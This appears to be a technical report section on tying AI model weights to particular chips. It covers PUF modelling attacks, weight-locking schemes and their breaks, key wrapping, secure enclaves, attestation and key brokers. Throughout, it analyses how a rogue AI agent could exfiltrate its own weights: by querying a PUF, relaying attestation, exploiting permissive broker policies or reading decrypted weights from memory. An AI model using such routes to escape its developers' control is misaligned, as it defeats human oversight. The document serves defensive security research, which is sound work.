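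Becker's attack relies on noise, so a very reliable XOR PUF might still have been safe. Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack*, using an attack that compares the responses to closely related challenges instead of repeating the same one. On a laptop, they modelled the components of simulated, noise-free XOR PUFs with up to 16 components. They also attacked a real circuit with nine components. Collecting the data took about 57 hours, and each training run took two or three minutes.

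The accuracy figures for these larger designs often describe each component separately, not the final response. If the components' errors are independent, sixteen models that are each 94% accurate would together predict only about 56% of the final responses, which is barely better than guessing. An attacker would have to refine the models before using them to impersonate a chip. Sayadi and colleagues also trained on the final responses, and their method predicted 93% of them for a noiseless ten-component PUF. The same training without chosen challenges did no better than chance.

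*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) makes the related point that accuracy can mislead when reported without the number of exposed pairs. The table below gives both for some of the main results, most of them on simulated circuits. It includes tests from *A Low-Dimension High-Fidelity Reliability Representation for Reliability-based Machine Learning Modeling* (Li and Zhuang, 2024). The training times come from different computers, so they show only the rough scale of the effort.

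| Design | Work | Data used | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter, 64 stages | Rührmair and colleagues | 2,555 pairs | 99% | 0.13 seconds |
| XOR, 4 components, 64 stages | Rührmair and colleagues | 12,000 pairs | 99% | 4 minutes |
| XOR, 6 components, 64 stages | Rührmair and colleagues | 200,000 pairs | 99% | 31 hours |
| Feed-forward, 8 loops, 128 stages | Rührmair and colleagues | 50,000 pairs | 99% (best of 40 attempts) | 3 hours per attempt |
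| XOR, 16 components, 128 stages | Becker | 500,000 challenges, each repeated | about 99% per component | 94 minutes per run |
| Interpose, 8 + 8 components, 64 stages | Li and Zhuang | 3 million challenges, each repeated | 95% | 6 hours |
| XOR, 16 components, 64 stages, no noise | Sayadi and colleagues | 5.4 million pairs | 94% per component | 13 minutes per run |

Millions of pairs may sound like a lot, but Becker's work on the radio tags suggested that an attacker could realistically collect billions.

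New designs continue to appear. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026), for instance, presents a PUF for small connected devices as resistant to machine-learning attacks. Such claims deserve limited weight because designers can test a circuit only against the attacks they know, which were often designed for older circuits. A new design may pass these tests only because nobody has yet built an attack for it.

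### A bound that does not depend on the algorithm

Fei and colleagues proposed a way to evaluate a PUF design before anyone has broken it. They define a game in which the attacker receives N random challenges with their responses, then must predict the response to a new random challenge. The attacker's advantage is the probability of a correct prediction minus one half. An advantage of 0 is no better than random guessing, and 0.5 means the attacker always predicts correctly.

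They then calculate, without training any program, how well the best possible attacker would do. This attacker considers every chip that a factory could produce from one design and discards those that disagree with the N known pairs. If 80% of the remaining chips respond to the new challenge with +1, the best prediction is +1. It will be right 80% of the time, which is an advantage of 0.3. No learning algorithm can do better on average with the same pairs.

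Fei and colleagues worked through an example of an arbiter PUF with three stages, for which the attacker knows three challenge-response pairs. They put the chance of predicting a fourth response at 72% (an exact calculation gives 71%). Larger designs are too complicated to solve this way, so they simulated more than a million chips with random delays and grouped those that gave identical responses to the known challenges. They then measured how large a majority of each group gave the same response to each new challenge.

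Even a single known challenge-response pair helped predict a chip's responses to other challenges. For a 64-stage arbiter PUF, it produced biases of about 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means that the chips consistent with the known pair are evenly split on the response and 1 means that they all agree. A bias of 0.2 lets an attacker predict correctly 60% of the time. For a feed-forward design, the biases were about 0.02 to 0.04.

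Enlarging the circuits beyond 32 stages, five XOR components or three feed-forward loops reduced the attacker's advantage only slightly. Actual attacks, however, became much harder over the same range. In one set of published results that Fei and colleagues cite, an arbiter PUF took 2,000 pairs to model, a six-component XOR PUF 800,000 and a seven-component one 2.4 million. The two findings are compatible because the game measures how much information the pairs contain, not how much work it takes to extract it. As with the cipher key, the information can be present but impractical to extract.

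This distinction matters for their most striking claim, that the configurable tristate PUF is not secure. This design switches between several kinds of circuit depending on the challenge, and they knew of no successful attack on it. They based the claim on a bias they found after one pair. The bias shows that the responses are not independent, but not that anyone could feasibly model the PUF. The history of other designs is a better reason to expect an attack.

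A good score would not prove that a design is safe either. The simulated chips are ideal, and the attacker in the game receives random challenges, sees each response once and never touches the chip. Becker's attack repeats challenges and Sayadi and colleagues' attack chooses them, so the bound covers neither. The method is also informative only when N is at most a few dozen pairs, while real attacks use hundreds or millions. Forty pairs already allow about a trillion different sets of responses, so hardly any two of a million simulated chips would match on all of them.

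### How far the designers' defences have held

In 2010 Rührmair and colleagues thought that designers could stay ahead of attackers for a while by building larger XOR PUFs. An eight-component design with 512 stages was feasible to manufacture and too large for their attacks to break. But each added component adds noise. If every component gives a wrong response 5% of the time, a four-component PUF is wrong about 17% of the time and an eight-component one about 28%. Becker's attack later removed most of the benefit of larger designs, because it uses that noise and the effort it requires grows slowly with the PUF's size.

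Designers can reduce the noise by reading each response several times and taking the majority. Li and Zhuang tested this on real ten-component circuits. With five readings per response, the best earlier attacks still succeeded up to 90% of the time. With 50 readings, those attacks failed every time on a million challenges. Li and Zhuang then developed a better way to represent the little noise that remained, and broke the circuits again. A year later, Sayadi and colleagues introduced an attack that didn't need noise.

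XOR PUFs that give each component a different challenge have resisted attack somewhat better. In *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs*, Li, Mursi and colleagues (2022) broke 64-stage versions with up to six components, but not those with seven or more. The result covers only two attack methods and assumes an interface that prevents attackers from querying the PUF freely. Without that restriction, the design is more vulnerable than an ordinary XOR PUF to attacks that use noise.

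Such an interface can also limit the total number of pairs that a chip reveals. Li and colleagues recommend lowering the limit as attacks improve. A chip that reaches the limit can no longer prove its identity this way, so the limit is less practical for chips that have to identify themselves often. If each check uses 256 responses, as the radio tags did, ten checks reveal enough to model a plain 64-stage arbiter PUF to 99% accuracy. Against the 2010 attack, a six-component XOR PUF would last about 780 checks, or roughly two years at one a day.

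A controlled PUF hides the raw responses altogether. The chip corrects errors in the responses, then releases only a hash, a scrambled summary that nobody can feasibly reverse. Rührmair and colleagues accept that this stops modelling attacks if the hash function is secure and the attacker cannot tap the signals inside the chip. This defence has held up best, but most of its strength comes from ordinary cryptography. *InterPUF* (2026), which presents a design for the layer that connects several chips in one package, reports that attacks on its protected interface do badly because the interface withholds the raw responses. When the researchers exposed those responses for testing, a standard method could model the plain arbiter circuits.

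Scrambling only the challenges is a weaker defense. Sayadi and colleagues note that a one-way function in front of the PUF would stop their attack, because the attacker could no longer choose what reaches the circuit. It would not stop Becker's attack, which only requires repeating a challenge.

Designers often try to do without cryptography because small devices have few logic gates to spare. Sayadi and colleagues cite a compact hash function that needs the equivalent of 865 gates, while a basic radio tag has perhaps 200 to 2,000 available for all its security. An AI accelerator has no such shortage, so much of the research on strong PUFs addresses a constraint that doesn't apply to chip binding. A chip maker therefore has little reason to accept the risks of an exposed strong PUF in a data-centre processor.

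### Why internal keys are a different case

These attacks do not show that chip binding fails. A modelling attack needs examples and a rule to learn from them, and a weak PUF used to derive an internal key provides neither. An attacker cannot collect examples from an SRAM PUF because its start-up pattern stays inside the chip. Even if part of the pattern leaked, it would reveal almost nothing about the other cells beyond any general bias towards 0 or 1, because each cell's state depends on its own transistors. Rührmair and colleagues stressed in both 2010 and 2013 that their attacks are not relevant to SRAM PUFs.

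A chip with a PUF-derived key sends out messages that depend on the key, such as signatures, and an attacker could record millions of them. But to learn the key from them, the attacker would have to break the signature scheme, which is equally hard whether the key came from a PUF or from fuses.

An exception can arise when a design derives its internal key from a strong PUF's responses to only a few of its many challenges. Modelling gives the attacker no advantage if the factory fixes those challenges permanently. But if someone selects them later, an attacker who has already collected many raw responses could model the PUF, learn the challenges and calculate the key. Rührmair and colleagues consider this a rare case, because the attacker would need malware with access to the PUF's internal interface or a physical tap on its signals. They add that comparable access would also defeat many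 ordinary weak PUFs.

Weak PUFs are immune to modelling, but this does not make them safer overall, because an attacker needs only one response to break a weak PUF and many to break a strong one. Reading that one response from inside a chip generally requires physical access or a serious flaw in the chip's protections.

### What the attacks rule out for chip binding

The attacks rule out a key broker that identifies accelerators by the raw responses of an arbiter-type PUF. They also rule out storing scrambled weights that software unscrambles by querying such a PUF. In either case, an attacker could replace the PUF with a program and run the model anywhere.

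The second scheme would be especially poor protection against self-exfiltration. An AI agent that can run code on an authorised chip might be able to query the PUF without limit during normal operation. Training a model to predict the PUF's responses would take a trivial share of the surrounding hardware's computing power, and unlike most attacks on hardware, this one would not require a human accomplice.

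The broker's own records are another weakness. Becker found that the maker of the radio tags had calculated each tag's delays and stored them on the tag in encrypted form, so that a verifier with the key could work out the expected responses. Any such verifier could also clone the tag. Storing a list of unused challenge-response pairs is less risky, but a thief who copies the list can still impersonate the chip until the pairs run out. An agent inside the developer's network might find that list easier to reach than the chip. A broker that checks signatures needs only the chip's public key, which can't be used to impersonate the chip.

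The attacks do not break schemes in which the PUF only produces a key that the chip uses internally to decrypt data or sign messages. They also fail against a controlled PUF with a sound hash function, as long as nobody can tap its internal signals. But a controlled PUF already requires error correction and cryptography on the chip, and a chip with both can use a key from an SRAM PUF instead. That is the simpler choice for an accelerator, and the security of the chip's identity then depends on keeping one key inside the chip.

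## Encrypting a model so that only chosen chips can run it

A secret key inside a chip can prove the chip's identity, but that alone doesn't stop a copy of the model from running on another computer that doesn't check for it. The second premise of chip binding is that the stored model is useless without that identity, so the key has to change the stored weights in some way.

### Identity, watermarks and binding

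The simplest way to use a chip's identity is to write software that checks it before running the model. *Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) points out that attackers have well-known ways to bypass such checks, and that the unlocked model then stays in memory, where it is easy to steal. Binding the model to the chip leaves no check to bypass, because a computer has only incorrect weights unless it uses the chip's secret to calculate the correct ones.

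DeepAttest, a system by Chen, Fu and colleagues, instead restricts a protected chip to approved models, which carry a fingerprint specific to that chip. It doesn't stop those models from running elsewhere.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that lets the owner prove that a suspected copy is a copy. Pan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, call this passive protection because it only helps after a theft. Proof of ownership is useful against a company the owner can sue, but not against rogue agents.

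PUFs can also help trace a leak. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, consider a thief who trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Each authorised device adds a faint pattern to the scores the teacher gives the possible answers. In the simplest version, the device replaces the scores z with z + εs, where s is a string of +1s and −1s from its PUF and ε sets the pattern's strength. The student learns the pattern too. The owner can later query the student, extract the pattern and look up the matching device.

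In one test with 20 image categories, identification of the device failed 44% of the time at a strength of 0.05. At 0.10 it succeeded every time, and the student's accuracy stayed at 70.8%. In another test, the pattern survived 50 more rounds of training on the original images, while the same amount of training on different images reduced the success rate to about 90%. But all the "devices" were segments of one physical chip's PUF response, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method can tell real chips apart.

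Lyu and colleagues state that they aim to trace theft, not prevent it. If an AI system had trained a copy of itself in this way, a trace might show the developer which machine to investigate, but it would not stop the copy from running.

### Training a network around a secret key

*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposed the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), in which a key is part of the network from the start of training. The owner can then publish the weights, because only a chip that holds the key can use them properly.

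A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. In the common type that HPNN uses, each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. HPNN assigns one bit of the key to each of a selected group of neurons. If the bit is 1, the hardware reverses the sign of the sum:

z = (−1)ᴷ × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

- z is the value that the neuron then passes on or replaces with zero.
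- K is the key bit, 0 or 1.
- The w's are the neuron's weights, the x's are its inputs, and b is a constant that it learns in training.

Suppose a neuron's key bit is 1 and its sum for some image is −3. The authorised chip changes the sign, so the neuron passes on 3, but on a chip without the key the sum stays at −3 and the neuron passes on 0. Training adjusts all the weights to suit these sign changes, so a network that runs without them makes mistakes throughout. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that accuracy fell by 73% to 80% without the key.

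Li, Zhao and colleagues broke the scheme in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They assumed an attacker who had the published weights and could send inputs to a working copy and see its outputs, but could not read the key from the hardware. Their attacks recovered every key bit in all 12 tests, which covered four types of network and keys of 32 to 196 bits. The fastest attack took a fifth of a second and the slowest just under two hours.

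An AI system that had copied its locked weights elsewhere might well have the access this attack needs. It could query the developer's working version from inside the company or perhaps as a paying customer, though public services usually return less detailed outputs than the attack used.

On larger networks, the lock had little effect even without an attack. Random wrong keys of 196 bits lowered the accuracy of an 18-layer image network only from 95.2% to 94.9%, while wrong keys of 128 bits lowered the smallest network's accuracy from 98.1% to 7.5%. This is probably because 128 bits affect 40% of the small network's 320 hidden neurons, but 196 bits affect only a very small fraction of the larger network's neurons.

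A thief can also retrain a locked model instead of looking for the key. According to Alam and Mukhopadhyay, an attacker with 10% of the original training data could restore HPNN-locked image classifiers to 82% accuracy on pictures of clothing and 79% on a set of everyday objects. Their own design, Deep-Lock, encrypts every weight of a trained model separately, using keys generated from one master key in the device. After the same retraining, models locked with Deep-Lock were no more accurate than random guessing.

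### Scrambling finished weights with a PUF

HPNN and Deep-Lock both store a key in the hardware, but a PUF can supply the key instead. *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property* (Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, first published in 2024, that encrypts only some of a model's weights. For each of these weights, the owner sends the PUF a random challenge, combines the response with the weight's bits by exclusive-or, and stores the scrambled weight and the challenge. When the model loads, the PUF responds to the same challenge, and a second exclusive-or restores the weight.

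They tested this on four small networks, encrypting part of one layer in each. Scrambling 5% of the layer's weights reduced accuracy significantly, and they judged that encrypting about 20% was enough protection. They left the other weights readable to save time, and suggest that a modest loss of accuracy might also make the lock harder to notice. Partial encryption may be a reasonable compromise against a competitor who copies an industrial robot, but its disadvantage against a model trying to run its own copy is that it leaves most of the weights intact.

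The design would be awkward to scale up. The program stores 12 bytes of extra data for each encrypted weight. If 20% of a trillion-weight model were encrypted, the extra data would take up 2.4 terabytes, more than the model itself at two bytes per weight. The PUF would also have to produce 3.2 trillion bits. At three million bits a second, a typical speed for a strong PUF, the model would take 12 days to load.

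Its PUF is also a weak point. The tests used a simulated XOR arbiter PUF, a type that machine learning has repeatedly broken. Dorfmeister and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model file but can't query the PUF. They acknowledge that an attacker who could query it could decrypt the model, and an AI agent on the authorised machine might be able to do so.

Pan and colleagues avoid the scaling problem by deriving one key for the whole model. The provider records the device's PUF response at registration, encrypts the model with a key derived from that response, and sends the encrypted model with the matching challenge. The device regenerates the key when needed and never stores it. The encryption shuffles the weights and changes their values, using techniques from image encryption that are fast on small devices. An AI accelerator has little need for these faster techniques, and standard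 ciphers have had far more scrutiny.

Even with a strong key, a model can be recovered if the scrambling is weak. In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked a scheme that swapped neighbouring columns of a small network's weights according to a 256-bit PUF key. Its designers had estimated that guessing the keys for all three layers would take 2⁷⁶⁸ attempts. Using the scrambled weights and 5,000 labelled images, without access to the PUF, the attackers recovered 85% of the key bits in about seven minutes. This was enough to raise the network's accuracy from 58% to 93%, compared with 96% for the original. They used the same key for all three layers to simplify the experiment, so separate keys might have taken longer to recover.

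The lock failed because a partly correct key produced a partly correct model, so an attacker could improve a guess gradually, as with an arbiter PUF. With a standard cipher, a partly correct key produces only noise, so the attacker can't tell which guesses are closer.

### Hard locks and soft locks

Clifford and Saravanan give formal definitions of what a lock should achieve. They divide all hardware into an authorised set A and an unauthorised set U. P(m, h) is the performance of model m on hardware h, from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect, and T(m, h) is the time the model takes to run. Any locked version of the model, L(m), should work normally on every authorised device a:

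P(L(m), a) ≈ P(m, a) and T(L(m), a) ≈ T(m, a)

A hard lock makes the model useless on every unauthorised device u:

P(L(m), u) ≈ 0

A soft lock only has to make it much worse or much slower there:

P(L(m), u) ≪ P(m, u) or T(L(m), u) ≫ T(m, u)

These definitions cover only what happens when somebody runs the locked model unmodified. The difficulty of removing a hard lock depends on three further properties.

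- **Destruction:** without the right fingerprint, the model does no better than random guessing. The column-swapping lock failed this test, because its scrambled network still scored over 50% on a task where guessing would score about 10%.
- **Encryption:** the stored weights reveal nothing useful about the originals, so an attacker has to try whole fingerprints one after another.
- **Indistinguishability:** a wrong guess produces numbers that look like real weights, so the attacker has to run the model each time to find out whether the guess was right.

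Ordinary encryption with AES, the most widely used standard cipher, provides the first two properties but not the third. Real weights mostly cluster around zero, while wrongly decrypted ones spread evenly over the whole range, so a simple statistical test can tell them apart. Clifford and Saravanan therefore tried spreading the weights evenly before encryption and reversing this after decryption. Any guess at the key then yields plausible-looking weights. A simple formula for the spreading ruined the model by turning a few extreme weights into infinities, so they used a lookup table of the model's actual weights instead. They also tried shuffling the weights, but this does not fully encrypt them because it leaves the original values unchanged.

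They tested all three methods on ResNet18, a small image classifier with about 10 million weights. With the right fingerprint, the model identified 95.4% of images correctly, the same as before locking. With a wrong fingerprint or none, it scored 10%, the same as random guessing among ten categories. These results show that the model is useless without the right fingerprint, but they are weak evidence that the lock is secure, because even a lock with only two possible keys could produce them.

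Soft locks work differently. Some chips can speed up a model that has had many of its weights set to zero, a process called pruning, and others cannot. Clifford and Saravanan trained models to work at one level of pruning and fail at another, by minimising

loss at the authorised level + λ × (ε − loss at the unauthorised level)²

Loss measures how wrong the model's answers are. The first term rewards accuracy on authorised hardware, while the second pushes the loss on other hardware towards a deliberately bad value, ε. The constant λ sets the balance between them. In one test, ResNet18 scored 93% at the authorised level and about 10% with a quarter of its weights pruned. The same method locked models to particular number formats in several cases, but it failed between two 8-bit formats, where it damaged the model on authorised hardware and made little further difference on other hardware.

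Retraining removed some of these locks. Image models locked against 50% pruning regained most of their accuracy in about five passes through the training data, but those locked against 5% or 25% pruning never reached the accuracy of an unlocked model. Language models recovered about as quickly as an ordinary model learns the same task. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights restored much of the accuracy without any training data.

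An attacker can also imitate the missing hardware features in software. For a language model with 2.7 billion weights, this cut the speed from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second. A commercial pirate might find that too expensive, but a rogue agent would need roughly twice the computing time for the same work, which would slow its spread but hardly prevent it.

Clifford and Saravanan warn that their locks are not secure by themselves, and they recommend combining them with established protections. They assume an attacker who has the locked model but not the authorised hardware, and they exclude physical access to that hardware and sophisticated side-channel attacks.

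### How hard the fingerprint is to guess

A hard lock can be no stronger than its fingerprint. A fingerprint of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, and Clifford and Saravanan measured the processor time needed to try them all on ResNet18 with plain AES as 0.3 × 2ᵇ seconds.

One fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. This number has five hexadecimal digits, so it contains at most 20 bits. At 0.3 seconds per guess, one processor could try all 2²⁰ possibilities in under four days, and a hundred working in parallel could do it in less than an hour. With a 256-bit fingerprint, one processor would need about 10⁶⁹ years.

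| Method | Destruction | Encryption | Indistinguishability | Time to try all 20-bit fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Yes | Yes | No | 3.6 days |
| AES after spreading the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | 16 days |
| Shuffling the weights | Yes | No | Yes | 33 days |

On this small model, indistinguishability makes the search four to nine times longer, which has the same effect as adding only two or three bits to the fingerprint. The benefit would be greater for a larger model that takes longer to run. With a 256-bit key, there is no practical reason to add indistinguishability.

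The four-day figure overstates the security of the clock fingerprint, because an attacker may not need to guess at all. The count identifies a family of GPUs, not an individual chip, so anyone who rents a GPU of the right type can read the fingerprint. Two of the GPU models tested, the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 8000, even gave the same count. Another fingerprint uses the tiny rounding errors that a GPU makes in long calculations. It is also the same on every GPU of one model running the same software, and it changes with the software version, so a routine update could lock out the owner.

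An SRAM PUF can supply 256 bits and distinguish individual chips, but Clifford and Saravanan took that figure from experiments by Van Aubel and colleagues on graphics cards from before 2015. Newer cards may not expose such a PUF, and if they do, an attacker who controls the machine can read it too.

*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) reviews 37 PUFs that work through software on existing devices, with a focus on protecting models on phones and other small devices. Some of these PUFs use memory, and others use the errors a processor makes when it runs too fast or at too low a voltage. Nobody has yet demonstrated a processor-based PUF on an unmodified commercial processor. Memory-based PUFs take from a few milliseconds to several minutes per response.

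Li and Merchant add that an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to query such a PUF repeatedly, replay old responses or alter the enrolment data. They also found that few of the studies measured how much unpredictability remains after error correction, so a nominal 256-bit key could be much easier to guess than its length implies.

### One model on many chips

One copy of a large model may need many accelerators, and a developer may run many copies. Encrypting the weights separately for each chip would waste a lot of storage. For a two-terabyte model and 10,000 chips, the encrypted copies would take up 20,000 terabytes.

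Cryptographic systems normally use two layers of keys for this. The developer encrypts the weights once with a random 32-byte model key, then encrypts ("wraps") that key separately for each authorised chip, so that only the secret inside that chip can unwrap it. With a common wrapping method, each wrapped key is 40 bytes long, so 10,000 of them total less than half a megabyte. Each chip's secret can come from a PUF, stabilised by a fuzzy extractor, or from fuses. Alternatively, a key broker can hold the model key.

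Decrypting a model with a trillion weights is practical. At the speed of Clifford and Saravanan's unoptimised code, it would take about eight hours on one processor or five minutes on a hundred, and it only has to be done when the model loads.

Key wrapping also makes it easy to replace a failed chip, since the developer only has to wrap the model key for the new one. In the design by Dorfmeister and colleagues, a planned replacement requires decrypting the model and encrypting it again for the new hardware. If the old part has already failed, the owner needs the original unencrypted model, which must therefore still exist. With key wrapping, the developer only needs to back up the 32-byte key. Attackers would want to steal that backup, but a small device built to protect keys can hold it.

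Clifford and Saravanan suggest that a model spread over several devices could use all their PUFs together. An attacker would then need every device, but the owner would too, so a single chip failure would destroy the combined fingerprint. If each chip had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a group of eight would have a 34% chance of at least one failure. Clifford and Saravanan also warn that ageing chips, small hardware revisions and driver updates could cause lockouts in large deployments.

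If chips share a model key, an attacker who extracts it from any one of them can decrypt every copy of the file. If each of 10,000 chips had a one in 100,000 chance of having its key extracted in a given year, the chance of at least one extraction that year would be nearly 10%. A developer could limit the damage by encrypting each portion of the model with a different key and giving each chip only the keys it needs. An attacker would then have to extract keys from several chips to decrypt the whole model, but the developer would have less freedom to move work between chips.

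Withdrawing a chip's authorisation is harder than granting it. The developer can delete the chip's wrapped key, but somebody may have kept a copy, which the chip can still unwrap. Encrypting the model again with a new key protects the new file, but not copies of the old one that are already outside the developer's control.

The encrypted file still needs guarding, even though only the 32-byte key is secret. A thief needs both but can steal them in either order, even years apart. An AI system might smuggle out the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak, so upload limits remain worthwhile.

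*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more radical approach by the company Taalas, which builds a model's weights permanently into a chip. Each chip can run only that model, at about 17,000 tokens per second per user, roughly ten times the speed of a GPU. The chip does not need to load a weight file, so the computers around it need not hold one. The developer still needs the weights to design the chip, and that original file needs the same protection as any other copy of the weights.

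### Two intruders

Suppose a developer has followed the best of this advice by encrypting a two-terabyte model with AES and a random 32-byte key, wrapping the key separately for each authorised chip, and deleting every unencrypted copy on disk. Two intruders then get into the developer's network.

One intruder has access to the storage system and copies the encrypted file and all the wrapped keys. Copying the file takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. The wrapped keys look as random as the encrypted weights, and guessing the model key would take far longer than the universe has existed. The intruder therefore can't use any of it without an authorised chip, so the second premise holds in this case.

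The other intruder controls a computer that is running the model and copies the decrypted weights from its memory, without touching the file. This requires neither the key nor the PUF, and the copy is an ordinary model that will run anywhere.

Decrypting each weight only when it is used would slow the copying. Deep-Lock decrypts its weights afresh for every query for this reason. Dorfmeister and colleagues' program leaves the whole model decrypted in main memory, and they suggest a similar improvement, but they note that a patient attacker can still collect each weight as it appears.

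An AI agent trying to copy itself with only a password for the storage system would get an encrypted file it couldn't use. But a developer might ask an agent to find faults in the software that runs the model, and let it read that computer's memory. Encryption on disk would not stop that agent from copying the weights from memory.

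## Secure enclaves and remote attestation for AI chips

Jang points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that an ordinary server's operating system, its hypervisor (the program that lets several virtual machines share one computer) and the cloud provider's administrative tools can all read decrypted weights in the server's memory. Anyone who takes control of one of these can copy the weights.

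The third premise of chip binding is that decrypted weights and keys never leave a protected boundary. It therefore requires hardware that isolates them from the rest of the machine, which secure enclaves are meant to provide. Remote attestation supports the fourth premise, that a distant party can tell a genuine chip from a fake. The industry sells the two together as "confidential computing".

### What an enclave keeps out

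Pattern Labs and Anthropic attribute three properties to a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. The hardware blocks all other programs, including the core of the operating system, from accessing the enclave's memory. It switches off debugging tools that would let somebody watch or alter the program inside. It can also produce a signed statement of the code it loaded. Software alone can't enforce these properties, because other software on the same machine could disable it.

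The enclave's design assumes that the attacker controls everything outside it, including the host computer, the network and the storage. An AI agent that had taken over the server's operating system would therefore still be unable to reach the weights. However, debugging the enclave's software may require starting it in a mode that lets an attacker inspect its contents, so developers must do this work without the real weights.

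The first enclaves were in main processors, and an enclave that covers only the processor leaves the weights readable on the GPU or other accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to extend protection to the accelerator. In the strictest, the accelerator has its own enclave and only that enclave can obtain the model key, so the processor just passes encrypted data along. In a less strict arrangement, the processor also has an enclave, which decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. If the accelerator has no enclave, the processor's enclave can take exclusive control of it, but the weights then travel between the two unencrypted, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this arrangement "not airtight".

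### Chip, software and behaviour

A valid attestation report identifies the chip and the software it loaded, but it does not show what that software is doing now.

The evidence about the chip is a built-in key with a vendor's certificate. The H100 has such a key, and Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) uses this kind of key to explain attestation. The private key belongs to the chip's root of trust, a small component that everyone has to trust because nothing beneath it can check it. If an attacker extracts the private key, or the root of trust misreports the software, every later check will rely on false evidence and still pass.

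A certificate doesn't record where the chip is now, so a stolen accelerator would still have a valid identity. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tests a way to check the location from outside, without a key from the vendor. In one run with an NVIDIA B200, 169 measuring stations on the internet placed the server within 44 km of its expected data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. A developer could use such a check alongside the certificate to detect when an authorised chip responds from another country.

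The evidence about software is a measurement, which is a hash of the program taken before it runs. During start-up, each program measures the next one and adds the result to a running value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Software can extend this value but can't set it directly, so a tampered program can't erase the record of itself. To reach the approved final value with different software, an attacker would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for the hash functions in use.

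A matching measurement proves that the software is what the developer expected, but not that it is safe. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, makes this point in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. If reviewers approve a serving program that includes a function for exporting weights, the program will pass attestation and still be able to export them.

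### Releasing a model key, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the exchange between an enclave and a key broker, and NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds what a server with GPUs must supply. The sequence for one server is roughly as follows.

1. The developer encrypts the weights, gives the key to the broker and writes a policy that lists the acceptable chips, firmware and measurements. The chip maker has already put a private key in each chip and signed a certificate for the matching public key.
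2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, an enclave that contains a whole operating system, and switches the GPU to its confidential mode. The hardware measures the software as it loads.
3. The server asks for the model key. The broker replies with a nonce, a random number that it will accept only once.
4. Software inside the enclave generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private half there. The processor and the GPU sign reports of their identities and measurements. The signed evidence also covers the nonce and the temporary public key.
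5. The broker follows each certificate up to the chip maker's root key and makes sure that the maker has not revoked it. It then checks the signatures and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the policy. If anything fails to match, it releases nothing.
6. The broker encrypts ("seals") the model key with the temporary public key, so that only this enclave can open it.
7. The enclave recovers the model key, decrypts the weights inside the boundary and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted channel.

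The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an attacker could record a good report and send it again months later, when the machine is running something else.

The temporary key prevents relaying. Suppose a rogue agent has copied the encrypted weights to its own server. It asks the broker for the model key, forwards the nonce to an authorised machine, and presents that machine's report as its own. Every signature is valid, but the broker encrypts the model key with the authorised machine's temporary public key, so the agent can't decrypt it. If the agent substitutes its own public key, the signature no longer matches the report.

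These measures don't help if the policy is too permissive. Many uses of confidential computing require only a genuine chip of the right type running approved software. Under that policy, a rogue agent that could reach the broker might rent an H100, run the approved software and receive the key in the normal way. The weights would stay inside the enclave, but the model would be running on a machine outside the developer's control. To tie a model to particular chips, the policy has to list them individually, and someone has to update the list as chips fail and new ones arrive.

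### The broker as a target

The easiest place to run a broker is the cloud provider's own key-management service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account with that provider could find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the policy to allow decryption outside an enclave, and then decrypt them.

A broker on the developer's own hardware avoids this but is hard to build well, because it is easy to make mistakes when checking attestation reports. Another option is to run the broker inside an enclave, so that the model key never exists outside an enclave. This is awkward because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose everything when they stop.

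An AI agent with a stolen account could also edit the broker's policy. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its system does not protect against. RAND's 2024 study calls for at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. Applying the same rule to the broker's policy would mean that one stolen account was not enough to change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key and keeping the broker offline except when a model needs to load.

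The policy can also go out of date. A developer might fix a flaw in its enclave software but forget to remove the old version's measurement from the approved list. An attacker could then start the old version on a genuine chip, pass every check and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave", and rate its effects as potentially devastating.

### NVIDIA's system and its cost

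According to Jang, NVIDIA began research on confidential GPUs around 2019 because one customer asked for them. The feature shipped with the H100 in July 2023 and became generally available in 2024. NVIDIA's documents describe two enclaves that work together, a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor and a protected session on the GPU.

According to NVIDIA, this should stop an administrator of the host computer from reading the virtual machine's memory and an attacker from taking readable weights off the disk. It does not protect against a malicious software image from the model's provider, vulnerable code inside the boundary, side channels or physical attack. The operator can still cut the power or refuse to start the machine. This is a weakness for customers who need reliable service, but an advantage for AI safety, because operators can switch off a model even when the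 enclave hides it from them.

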